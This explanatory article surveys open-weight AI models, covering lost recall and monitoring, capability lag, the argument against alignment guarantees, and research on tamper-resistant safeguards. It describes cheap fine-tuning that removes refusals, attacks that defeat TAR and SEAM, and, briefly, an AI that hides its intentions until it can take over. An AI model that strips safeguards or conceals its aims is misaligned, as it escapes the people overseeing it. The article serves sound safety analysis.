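# Open-weight AI models: alignment guarantees and the concentration of power

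## What does publishing a model's weights give away?

Anyone may download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight AI model, which are the numbers it learned in training. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, so other people can use the model only through a service such as a chat website or an API (an interface through which other software sends the model requests). The choice between the two matters more now that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, and a developer cannot take back weights it has published.

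People disagree about whether publishing a model's weights is mainly a danger or mainly a protection, but both sides start from the same technical facts. Most of these concern what the developer can no longer do after the release.

### What is in the download

A language model is a long calculation that turns text into numbers, combines them with billions or trillions of weights, and produces a probability for each fragment of text that might come next. Training starts with random weights. The developer runs the calculation on an enormous body of text, measures how badly it predicted, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats these steps many times. The software that performs the calculation is fairly short, and good versions of it are free, but the weights are expensive to produce. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International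 AI Safety Report*, put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. A person who downloads such a model's weights gets the result of that spending for free.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in November 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At two bytes each they fill about 5.6 terabytes, and rounding them to half a byte each still leaves 1.4 terabytes. That is more than a single home computer can realistically handle, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. So running the largest models requires owning or renting the right servers.

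Journalists and companies often call such models "open source", which is usually wrong. In software, the term implies published source code and a licence with few conditions. Most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and training code, so outsiders can use and alter the finished model but cannot rebuild it. Bengio and colleagues place models on a scale from fully closed to fully open. Google's Flamingo, which outsiders could not use at all, is at the closed end. Models available through an app or an API are further along, followed by models such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, whose weights are available without the training data and code. Models at the open end have published weights, data and code, with no restrictions on use. Publishing the weights matters most to the dispute over release, because data and code make a model easier to study but nobody needs them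 to run or change it.

Changing it usually means fine-tuning: further training of a finished model on a small amount of data to alter its behaviour. In its simplest form each step is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta \, \nabla L(w; D)$$

where $w$ stands for the weights, $D$ for the chosen data, $L$ for the model's error on that data, $\nabla L$ for the direction in which the error grows fastest, and $\eta$ for the size of the step. This is the same operation as the original training, with a different $D$ and far fewer steps. Whoever holds $w$ picks $D$. A clinic can pick medical notes, and speakers of a small language can pick texts in it. Somebody else can pick examples in which the model complies with requests that it used to refuse.

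Some closed developers also sell fine-tuning, but the customer has to give them $D$, and they can inspect it and refuse the job. This check is imperfect. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that several of the studies showing how fine-tuning undoes safeguards used these services.

### Two places to put a safeguard

Developers restrict their models in two places, the weights and the service around the model. With a weight-level limit, the model has learned to refuse certain requests or never learned the relevant facts. System-level safeguards are part of the service and include filters, usage monitoring and the power to close an account.

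Suppose someone asks a model on a hosted service to write an email that looks as if it comes from a neighbour's bank and asks her to confirm her password. A filter may block the request before it reaches the model. If the request gets through, the model may refuse because of its training. If the model writes the email anyway, a second filter may catch it. The developer may also see in its logs that the same account has asked for forty such emails this week, and can close the account.

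The model's trained refusal is the only safeguard still operating on a downloaded copy. There is no filter unless the user installs one, no log that the developer can read and no account to close. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer can publish filters alongside the weights, which is useful to an honest business building a product, but that anyone running the model can trivially disable them. The refusal itself is stored in the weights, which the user is free to edit. How well refusals survive deliberate editing is a separate research question, but they can be weak even in an unedited model. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describe giving hacking tasks to V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model occasionally refused, but it complied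 after the testers repeated the request a small number of times.

A test of Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K3 by UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, shows the difference between the two layers. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) or from carrying out simulated attacks. The closed American models in the same comparison were tested with system-level safeguards switched off, to measure the most they could do. The public versions of those models have the safeguards on, and ordinary customers cannot turn them off.

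### What the developer can no longer do

The clearest loss is the ability to recall a model, which Casper and colleagues illustrate with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version was excessively sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily, and that it encouraged self-harm. OpenAI was able to restore the previous version for everyone because people used the model through its service. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote. OpenAI cannot reverse that release. If evaluators found a comparable fault in the model, the company could only publish a corrected version and ask people to switch.

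Sites like Hugging Face can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues consider this a real barrier to casual misusers. It does nothing about copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. The asymmetry is a simple one, which Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, count among the defining features of managing these risks: a developer can open a closed model at any later date, but nobody can close an open one. (The framework is the joint work of Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.ai, which itself publishes leading open-weight models, so it is not the work of people hostile to the practice.)

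A developer that publishes a model's weights loses the ability to repair every copy, just as it loses the ability to recall them. The host of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once, but a fix to an open-weight model reaches only the people who choose to install it. When many products rest on the same few base models, as Tse and colleagues observe, an unrepaired flaw can make them fail together.

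A developer that publishes its model's weights also loses sight of how the model is used. A company that hosts its model can check who its customers are, look for patterns of abuse, trace an incident to an account, and mark the output so that others can recognise it as machine-made. It can do none of this for copies that run on other people's computers. The developer may not know even roughly how many copies exist or what people use them for, which makes both the harm and the benefit hard to measure.

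A model's licence still applies after its weights are released, but the developer can't always enforce it. Moonshot's own licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro lets people use, modify and redistribute the model. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a company that sells access to the model and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement, and a product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name. These conditions apply to businesses large enough to find and sue. A licence has no practical force against someone running a private copy to write fraudulent emails, because the developer cannot cut off access and will probably never learn of the breach.

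Each of these losses benefits someone else. AISI lists among the benefits of open weights that users do not have to send data back to the provider and can rely on a model that the provider cannot change or withdraw. A hospital that does not want patient records on a foreign company's servers wants the same lack of monitoring that worries a security agency.

### How far behind the open models are

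How much a release gives away also depends on how good the model is. This is usually measured by capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. The research group Epoch AI keeps a running set of estimates on one page, *Open-weight models*. AISI produces its own estimates for hacking ability, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gave an earlier figure from outside data.

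| Estimate | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability, on average | About 3 months |
| AISI | December 2025 | General performance, from outside data | 4–8 months |
| Bengio and colleagues | February 2026 | Prominent benchmarks | Under 1 year |
| Casper and colleagues | 2026 | General capability, from sources of 2024 and 2025 | 6–12 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Epoch's index of general capability | 4 months |
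| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated network attacks | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Epoch's index of hacking ability | 6–7 months |

These figures measure different things, and some are hard to reconcile. Bengio and colleagues estimate a lag of about a year from a chart of Epoch's 2025 data, which combines 39 benchmarks into a single scale. In its own summary that October, Epoch reported an average lag of three months. Both estimates are rough, and the difference probably comes from which models one compares and the period over which one averages.

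AISI based its estimate on two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, the open-weight GLM-5.2 from Z.ai (June 2026) did about as well as Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), which puts the lag at four months. The other test was a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which the testers think would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), a lag of nearly seven months. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has fewer such simulations than short tasks. Its internal tests through most of 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months, so by its own measure the gap had narrowed. It is unclear whether the gap kept narrowing, because Epoch's October figure of six to seven months, for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3, comes from a different set of tests.

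All of these numbers give the age of the closed models that today's open ones equal, which does not settle when open models will equal today's closed ones. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded, and AISI says it cannot predict from its estimate whether open models will repeat them. In the joint test of Kimi K3 that July, the gap was still wide. K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, ahead of GLM-5.2 at step 11, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

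Measuring the lag in months can also make a difference in ability look smaller than it is. The four months that Epoch AI measured in May 2026 corresponded to 8 points on its index, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. The gap varies a good deal by task. In Moonshot's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of working at a computer's command line, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. On HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard academic questions, it scored 39.4% against 60.9%. Someone who wants a cheap coding assistant would therefore see a much smaller lag than someone who wants help with research-level science.

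### Who publishes weights today

As of late 2026, the leading open-weight developers are Chinese. When IT之家 reported the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model ranked first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall on Agent Arena, a ranking based on more than 17,500 sessions of real work. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models on Epoch's hacking index in October. The other main developers are DeepSeek, whose R1 was the first open-weight model to come close to the best closed models, in January 2025, and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models.

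American companies publish weights as well, though generally not those of their strongest models. OpenAI released gpt-oss but kept its GPT-5 series closed, and Google DeepMind published Gemma 4 in April 2026 but offers its Gemini models only as a service. That same month, Meta, long the best-known American advocate of open release through its Llama models, made Muse Spark available only through an API. Alibaba likewise kept Qwen3-Max closed while publishing other Qwen models. The same company often releases both open and closed models, and its past openness is a weak guide to whether it will publish the weights of its next one.

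### A guarantee and a balance of power

An alignment guarantee is a justified assurance that a model will keep to its intended aims and limits wherever it runs. This is a demanding standard because it has to cover both misuse, where a person deliberately does harm with the model's help, and loss of control, where an AI system acts against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct it. Tse and colleagues find that open release increases the risk of misuse, but they see no substantial evidence that it increases the risk of loss of control, so they leave that off their list of the risks it amplifies.

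Power is concentrated when a few people or organizations have capabilities that others can neither match nor check. To check them, others must be able to find out what they are doing and object effectively. A company can be rich without having this kind of power.

Critics of open release argue that anyone with a copy of the weights can alter it, run it unobserved and pass it on. An alignment guarantee that depends on the weights can therefore cover the file the developer published but not every copy in use. If the model is capable enough, a single altered copy could cause serious harm.

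Defenders of open weights argue that when a powerful technology is available only through its makers' services, a few companies and the governments able to direct them decide who may use it and for what. Publishing the weights gives everyone else a copy that these companies and governments cannot switch off, change or monitor, and so some ability to match their capabilities and check their power.

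## Why would open weights rule out a guarantee of alignment?

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that open-weight AI is "impossible to permanently align" because no central authority controls it. He applies this both to people misusing a model and to a model turning against people. A developer can train its model not to hack, but anyone who downloads the weights can train it to hack again. Alexander describes himself as neutral on open weights and is not calling for a ban.

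Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The model's safety rests on a property of its weights.
2. Anyone who holds the weights can change that property for far less than it cost to train the model.
3. Nobody can recall the copies or watch what their holders do with them.
4. Among many holders, at least one will make the change.
5. One altered copy is enough to cause the harm in question.

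If all five premises are true, nobody can justifiably promise that the harm won't happen, however carefully the developer trained the original model. But few people defend all five. Casper and colleagues state the first three and supply evidence for the fourth. Alexander relies on the second and third but doubts the fifth for most of the harms people have in mind. The people who support the fifth most firmly fear loss of control and think that one uncontrollable system anywhere would endanger everyone.

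### What is left to rely on

The first premise holds because a download includes only the safeguards that are in the weights. Tse and colleagues infer that the remaining risk depends largely on whether the model's safety training survives further training by someone else. This is true of the model, but a person planning an attack usually also needs materials, money, skill or a target with an unrepaired flaw, none of which is in the weights.

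The third premise, that nobody can recall or watch the copies, holds for private copies but less well for altered models that people share openly. Casper and colleagues describe methods that reconstruct a model's family tree from its weights alone, so an investigator can sometimes tell which release an altered model came from. Tse and colleagues suggest monitoring altered versions posted on public sites, and studying abuse of similar closed services for hints about how people use downloaded models. They accept that most of the gap in monitoring would remain.

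### Two versions of the claim about retraining

People who say that anyone can remove a model's safeguards may be making a strong claim, that no limit in the weights can survive unlimited retraining, or a weaker one. Casper and colleagues accept the strong claim. They hold that a user can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data.

The strong claim, that no open-weight model can be guaranteed to stay aligned under unlimited retraining, is nearly true by definition, so it proves little. Unlimited retraining includes training a new model from scratch, and anyone who can afford that doesn't need the download. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) excludes such people from its analysis for a similar reason. It also proves a more useful result about attackers with smaller budgets. One broad family of defences makes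 fine-tuning very slow, but an attacker who understands the method can restore the normal speed with a linear increase in the size of the model.

The weaker claim is that safety training is currently cheap to remove. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing. This claim rests on experiments, so better defences could make it false.

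The argument needs only the weaker claim, but then its conclusion holds only while removal stays cheap. If removal cost $10 million instead of $200, it would still cost far less than training, so the second premise would hold. But far fewer holders could afford it, so the prediction that one of them will make the change would be much less secure. Casper and colleagues describe the realistic aim of defences as making harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous, which would make the change less likely but could not guarantee that no one makes it.

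### Someone among many

The argument assumes that somebody will make the change, and people have already done so with ordinary safeguards. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They also report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

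Many of the people who alter models have no criminal purpose. The company Nous Research built its Hermes 4 models partly from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and advertises them as neutrally aligned. In *Hermes 4 Technical Report*, Teknium, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested them on 166 requests of kinds that leading models typically refuse. The largest Hermes 4 scored 57.1 with its reasoning switched on, compared with 21.7 for the original Llama. A higher score means fewer refusals, except in three categories, including self-harm and human trafficking, where the company wants the model to refuse and the scoring is reversed. Nous Research sees the higher score as an improvement, and many of its users presumably agree. Other people weaken safeguards unintentionally, because fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can erode a model's refusals, as Tse and colleagues note.

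Fewer people are able and willing to cause graver harms. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues point out that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is highly motivated malicious actors. But the person who wants to do harm need not be the one who can alter the model. Tse and colleagues sort holders into four tiers, from ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools to well-resourced groups with the means of a developer. A professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model, which ordinary users can then run without special skill. There also seems to be somebody willing to attempt almost any harm. In April 2023 an anonymous developer instructed an AI agent called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity, though the agent achieved nothing and ran on a company's closed models.

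Some arithmetic shows how numbers work against a guarantee. If $N$ holders each have a yearly chance $p$ of making a dangerous altered copy, and they act independently, the chance that none of them does is

$$P(\text{none}) = (1-p)^N \approx e^{-Np}$$

The figures in this example are invented. If 10,000 people or groups hold a model's weights, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of making a dangerous copy, about ten of them will do so in an average year, and the chance that nobody does is about 0.005%. If five closed developers each have a 2% chance per year of letting a dangerous version out, the chance that none of them does is about 90%, even though each developer is twenty times as likely to fail as each holder.

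| Who might make or release a dangerous copy | Number | Yearly chance for each | Chance that nobody does in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holders of an open model | 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.005% |
| The same, if only a tenth of them are able to | 1,000 | 0.1% | 37% |
| The same, if removal is a hundred times less likely | 10,000 | 0.001% | 90% |
| Closed developers | 5 | 2% | 90% |
| Closed developers with poor security | 5 | 10% | 59% |

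The open model would match the five closed developers only if each holder's chance of failure fell to about one in 100,000. The closed developers have no guarantee either, since the chance that none of them fails drops to 36% over ten years.

The assumption of independence matters at least as much as the numbers, because all 10,000 holders have the same model. If no amount of fine-tuning can make it do the dangerous thing, they all fail together. Suppose there is an even chance that the model lacks the ability. The chance that nobody makes a dangerous copy is then just over 50%, rather than the 0.005% that applies when people already know the model can be made dangerous.

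### When is one copy enough?

The calculation so far counts dangerous altered copies, but not how often they lead to disaster. Let $q$ be the chance that one such copy does. The chance of a year without disaster is then roughly $e^{-Npq}$. If one copy in a hundred leads to disaster, the open model with 10,000 holders has a 90% chance of a safe year, the same as the five closed developers' chance of letting nothing out. If one in 10,000 does, the chance is 99.9%. The fifth premise, that one copy is enough, sets $q$ at or near 1. The argument depends mostly on this premise, because changing $q$ can move the result from near-certain failure to near-certain safety, and nobody has measured $q$ for any catastrophic harm.

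For many harms it is plainly false. Fraud, harassment and most hacking do damage in proportion to how many people attempt them, and societies already live with a lot of all three. Nobody asks a technology to guarantee that no fraud will ever occur. Alexander expects criminals with open models to cause billions of dollars of damage, and governments to react strongly once they do.

The premise is more plausible for biological weapons. A person who mainly needs instructions and help with failed experiments needs little computing power, so a single copy of the model would provide all the AI help needed. If the weapon spreads from person to person, one success is a catastrophe. Alexander still doubts that events would go this way. The median death toll in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist incidents by non-state groups is zero, and most of the classic agents, such as anthrax and ricin, don't scale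 to mass casualties. He also expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so the first deaths would provoke a ban while the danger was still limited. But he concedes that there may be no small attack to serve as a warning, because attacks are so rare and AI progress is so fast.

His reply has another weakness. Because released weights cannot be recalled, a ban after the first attack would stop the next release but leave every earlier copy in place. Waiting is safe only if every model developers released before the attack is of the "twice as effective" kind. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns against treating the absence of catastrophic misuse so far as evidence of safety. That is a little too strict, since years without such misuse are some evidence about the models available then, though poor evidence about much stronger ones.

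The argument applies less well to loss of control than to misuse, because loss of control can happen without anyone removing a safeguard. If the developer failed to align the model, it is dangerous even if nobody modifies it and even if it stays inside a closed company. Alexander says that nobody currently knows how to align AI, so the large companies have no success for hobbyists to undo. Open release does, however, give access to people who would run a capable system without precautions, out of curiosity or carelessness, and it removes the developer's power to shut the system down.

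Whether one such system would be enough depends on what it could do from a modest start, in a world that also contains stronger models. Alexander estimates that the closed developers are about six months ahead and thinks they could use that time to warn others and prepare if their own models are aligned, which is a big assumption. He worries more about takeover by a superintelligent AI than about criminals, because criminals' early crimes would serve as warnings, while a clever enough AI would hide its intentions until it was ready. But that worry is about the most capable models, which are closed.

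### Abilities that appear after release

Even if a developer publishes only models that are too weak to be dangerous, those models may become dangerous later, because new training methods can draw out skills that nobody could previously get from the same weights. Casper and colleagues call this a capability overhang and say that researchers understand it poorly for open-weight models.

A common illustration starts with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in July 2024, before OpenAI showed its first "reasoning" model, a kind that writes out long chains of working before it answers. In January 2025, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed in *s1* how little it could take to add this skill to an existing model. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on 1,000 hard questions with worked solutions generated by Google's Gemini. The training took 26 minutes on 16 graphics chips, which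 *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) prices at a few tens of dollars. On a 2024 American mathematics competition for strong school students, the original Qwen model solved 26.7% of the problems and the new one solved 50%. The new model's score rose to 56.7% when the researchers also made it keep working each time it was about to stop.

People concerned about open weights soon pointed out that the same recipe should work on Llama 3.1 405B. If so, Meta had published a capable reasoning model in July 2024 without anyone knowing it. Muennighoff and colleagues didn't test that model, but Hermes 4 comes close to a test. The version that Nous Research built from Llama 3.1 405B solved 81.9% of the same competition's problems with reasoning switched on and 11.4% with it switched off. (The second figure is for Hermes itself, so it is not a measurement of the original Llama.)

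The prediction was right about the ability but underestimated the price. Nous Research used about 5 million examples and 71,616 hours on Nvidia's B200 chips to train Hermes 4, which would cost nearly $290,000 at an assumed $4 an hour. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists a similar effort, Llama-Nemotron, which needed 140,000 chip-hours for just one stage of training. A casual misuser could not afford this, but a company or a well-funded criminal group could. The further training is also small compared with the original training. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 15.6 trillion fragments of text with 16,000 chips, while the further training for Hermes 4 processed 56 billion, or about 0.4% as many.

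The example is less alarming because the new skill came largely from newer models. Muennighoff and colleagues took their worked solutions from Gemini, and Nous Research took some of its from DeepSeek's R1. By the time Hermes 4 appeared, anyone could download an updated R1, which scored slightly higher on the same problems. An old model that catches up this way adds little to the danger if a better one is already free. It would matter much more if developers had stopped publishing their strongest models to contain some ability, and people could still draw that ability out of weights published years earlier.

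A test at release can establish what people can get out of a model today, but it is much weaker evidence of what they will get out of it in two years, which limits what the developer can promise. When a new method appears, the developer of a closed model can repeat the test and act on the result, while the developer of an open one can only report any problem it finds.

### Closed models are exposed too

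Defenders of open release answer that closing the weights doesn't remove the problem. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. Thieves and spies have strong reasons to try to steal the leading companies' weights. Some closed developers also sell fine-tuning services that let customers alter a model without downloading it.

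Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, bases his argument on the last of these. He cites an experiment in which researchers broke the safety training of OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than $0.20. The same attack worked on the open-weight Llama 2. Gomes concludes that restricting open weights blocks one route of attack but does not fix the underlying weakness. He adds that restriction without a supervised alternative may push people towards smuggled chips, foreign providers and unapproved tools, where nobody can audit what they do.

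Toh and Jain, who want regulators to keep the most capable models out of public download, accept that the attack works on closed models. They reply that a provider can detect the attack and cut off the customer, and that neither is possible with downloaded weights. The reply is sound, but its strength depends on how often the provider notices. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a closed service has 10,000 fine-tuning customers, each with a 0.1% yearly chance of trying to make a dangerous version. If the provider stops 99 attempts in 100, there is a 90% chance that none succeeds in a year. If it stops 90 in 100, the chance is 37%. A closed developer that sells fine-tuning without looking closely at the data therefore loses much of its advantage, though it can still end the service.

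A stolen model cannot be recalled, just like a published one. A leak to the public is as bad as a release, but a thief usually has reasons not to share the model. A government that steals a rival's model gains nothing by posting it for everyone, so a theft may add one dangerous holder, while a release adds thousands.

The objection therefore refutes the claim that closed weights guarantee alignment, but it doesn't show that open and closed weights are equally risky. Gomes's point about displacement is about whether a restriction would achieve its purpose, so it could be right even if every premise of the argument against open weights were true.

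### What a developer can still promise

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't guarantee how every copy will behave, at least if people could make the model dangerous, but it may be able to guarantee limits on what any copy can do. OpenAI attempted such a guarantee before it published gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company fine-tuned private versions of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker might. Its safety advisers concluded that even these versions fell short of the level of danger that the company calls "High". Because the finding concerns altered copies, it covers what other people might make from the weights as well as the model OpenAI published.

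An assurance of this kind is only as good as the attack used to test the model, and it weakens as training methods improve. OpenAI can test its models with some of the best training tools in the world, but Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes rigorously estimating worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering as an unsolved problem. The assurance also becomes harder to give as models improve, because a fine-tuned version will eventually fail the test.

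OpenAI also found that another open-weight model already scored about as well on most of its biology tests, so the release was unlikely to add much to what people could do. The same could be true of a dangerous model, so a low marginal risk doesn't show that the total risk is low. Tse and colleagues place more hope in abilities that a model never learned, because the weights contain nothing for a user to reactivate, though a user may still be able to supply the missing knowledge.

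Honest users can have much firmer assurance about their own copies. Rosati and colleagues distinguish preventing accidents from resisting attackers, and much can be done to prevent accidents. A hospital that downloads a model can test that exact file on its own cases, and the results stay valid as long as the hospital keeps the file unaltered and uses it in the same way.

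## Can limits be built into weights so that they survive modification?

Nobody has yet built a limit into a model's weights that a determined person can't remove, but some limits are much harder to remove than others. Tamper resistance is how well a limit survives deliberate modification of the weights. It is low when the model is able to do something dangerous but has been trained to refuse. It is much higher when the model never learned the relevant facts, because the user then has to supply them.

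### What a refusal hides

Removing a model's refusals is common and cheap. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk from late 2025, Casper said that Hugging Face hosted about 7,000 models altered in this way. Casper and colleagues report that even an attack lasting thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

An altered model's capabilities then depend on what it had already learned. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured this for two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. It multiplied the rate at which a model complied with dangerous requests by the rate at which it correctly answered harmless questions that call on similar knowledge. A model therefore scores 0 if it refuses every dangerous request or gets every harmless question wrong.

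On biology, most of the Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests while their safeguards were intact, so their scores stayed below 0.05 whatever their size. After the researchers removed the safeguards, the models complied with up to 95% of the requests. The removal barely changed the models' knowledge, which rose with size from about 55% correct answers for the model with 1 billion weights to about 85% for the one with 405 billion. At 95% compliance, those accuracies would give scores of roughly 0.52 and 0.81. So the gap between guarded and unguarded abilities widens as models grow, and a developer that tests only the guarded version will see almost none of the increase.

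The combined score is a rough proxy, since a model may be worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones. But Dombrowski and colleagues also measured knowledge separately and found that refusal training left the knowledge in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, reports a similar view that safety fine-tuning often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain.

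### Training against tampering

A developer can try to train the model so that its refusals resist further training. The best-known attempt is TAR (tampering attack resistance), which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, explain how it works. The developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning on the current weights and measures how harmful the resulting model is. The developer then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less, and repeats the process hundreds of times. In simplified form, the training looks for weights that minimise

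$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim A}\big[H(a(w))\big] + \lambda\, U(w)$$

where $w$ stands for the weights, $a$ for an attack drawn from the set $A$ that the developer simulates, and $a(w)$ for the weights after that attack. $H$ measures how harmful the attacked model is, $U$ how much ordinary ability the defended model has lost, and $\lambda$ how much the developer cares about that loss.

The weak point is $A$. Training makes the weights resist the simulated attacks, but a real attacker can use one that the developer didn't simulate. SEAM, a newer method, is designed to link harmful and ordinary abilities so that training the model to do harm also ruins it for everything else.

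People who invent such defences often report that their models withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues reviewed this work and found that when other researchers attack the models, even the best defences last only several hundred steps. Some of that difference may come from the units, since a training step usually processes several examples. At 16 examples per step, 500 steps cover 8,000 examples. But outside testers also try attacks and settings that the inventors didn't, and a defence that holds against one often fails against another.

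Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TamperBench* by attacking 21 open-weight models, five of which had special defences, in nine ways, with 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, since a model too damaged to answer sensibly isn't much of a threat. They then scored its answers to harmful requests from 0, for a refusal, to 1, for a specific and convincing answer. Under the worst attack, every model scored above 0.74.

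TAR did better than most defences, but at a high price. The version that its inventors published lowered the worst score by 0.12. It also got only about 18% of the general test right, compared with about 45% for the same model without TAR. (Some 8 points of that drop came from answers in the wrong format.)

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, using three models. Two of the defences cut the Llama models' general score to between 7% and 9%, and the models still gave harmful answers after an attack. Four others made almost no difference on two of the three models.

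The defences worked better against weak attacks. In a much shorter attack, with only a few harmful examples mixed into the data, a carefully tuned version of one defence reduced a Qwen model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. This could help an honest company whose fine-tuning data happens to contain some bad examples, but it does little against someone who is trying to remove the safeguards and can train for longer.

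In May 2026 Kuo and colleagues reported that simple, well-known attacks on models protected by TAR or SEAM raised the rate of harmful answers from mostly under 10% to between 16% and 96%.

### Making a model forget

Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself, leaving a model ignorant of one subject but otherwise normal. In RMU, a leading method, the developer picks some texts for the model to unlearn and others for it to retain. Further training pushes the model's internal response to the first set towards a random pattern, while keeping its response to the second set steady.

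A model may still have knowledge that RMU appears to have removed. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compared RMU with removing a subject from the training data, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. At first, the RMU model was much worse at predicting medical text than the models trained without the medical material. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on medical articles. The RMU model recovered almost at once, while the others improved gradually, as expected of models learning the material for the first time. RMU seems to have blocked the model's access to knowledge it still had.

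This is probably because a model stores many subjects in the same weights. Nobody knows how to remove virology from a trained network while leaving the rest of biology intact.

### Leaving the knowledge out

The most durable results so far come from keeping hazardous material out of the original training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford did this for material related to biological weapons.

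Their filter had two stages. To build it, they had a language model list the characteristic terms in 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. A simple program searched the training data for these terms and passed any document that contained fewer than two, which was about 92% of documents. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, then selected which of the rest to drop. It used less than 1% of the computing that went into training the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two or more of the terms, which also removed a good deal of harmless science.

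They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion fragments of text. They tested the models' knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects close to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of these questions right, so the test needed correcting. (The same weakness affects the Safety Gap figures, so the smallest Llama model's 55% may reflect very little knowledge.) On a corrected version, in which a model has to judge each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of ability on tests unrelated to biology.

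The filtered models also resisted attempts to teach them the missing subject. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million fragments of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after training withstood. The test ended there, after two passes through the data, so nobody knows how much more fine-tuning it would take to teach them the subject. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text, which quickly undid one of the other defences, had no effect on the filtered models.

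In a University of Oxford announcement, Casper said that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. O'Brien and colleagues are more cautious in the paper, writing that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms and that someone able to run a hundred steps could almost certainly run more. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost around $140 at an assumed $4 per chip-hour.

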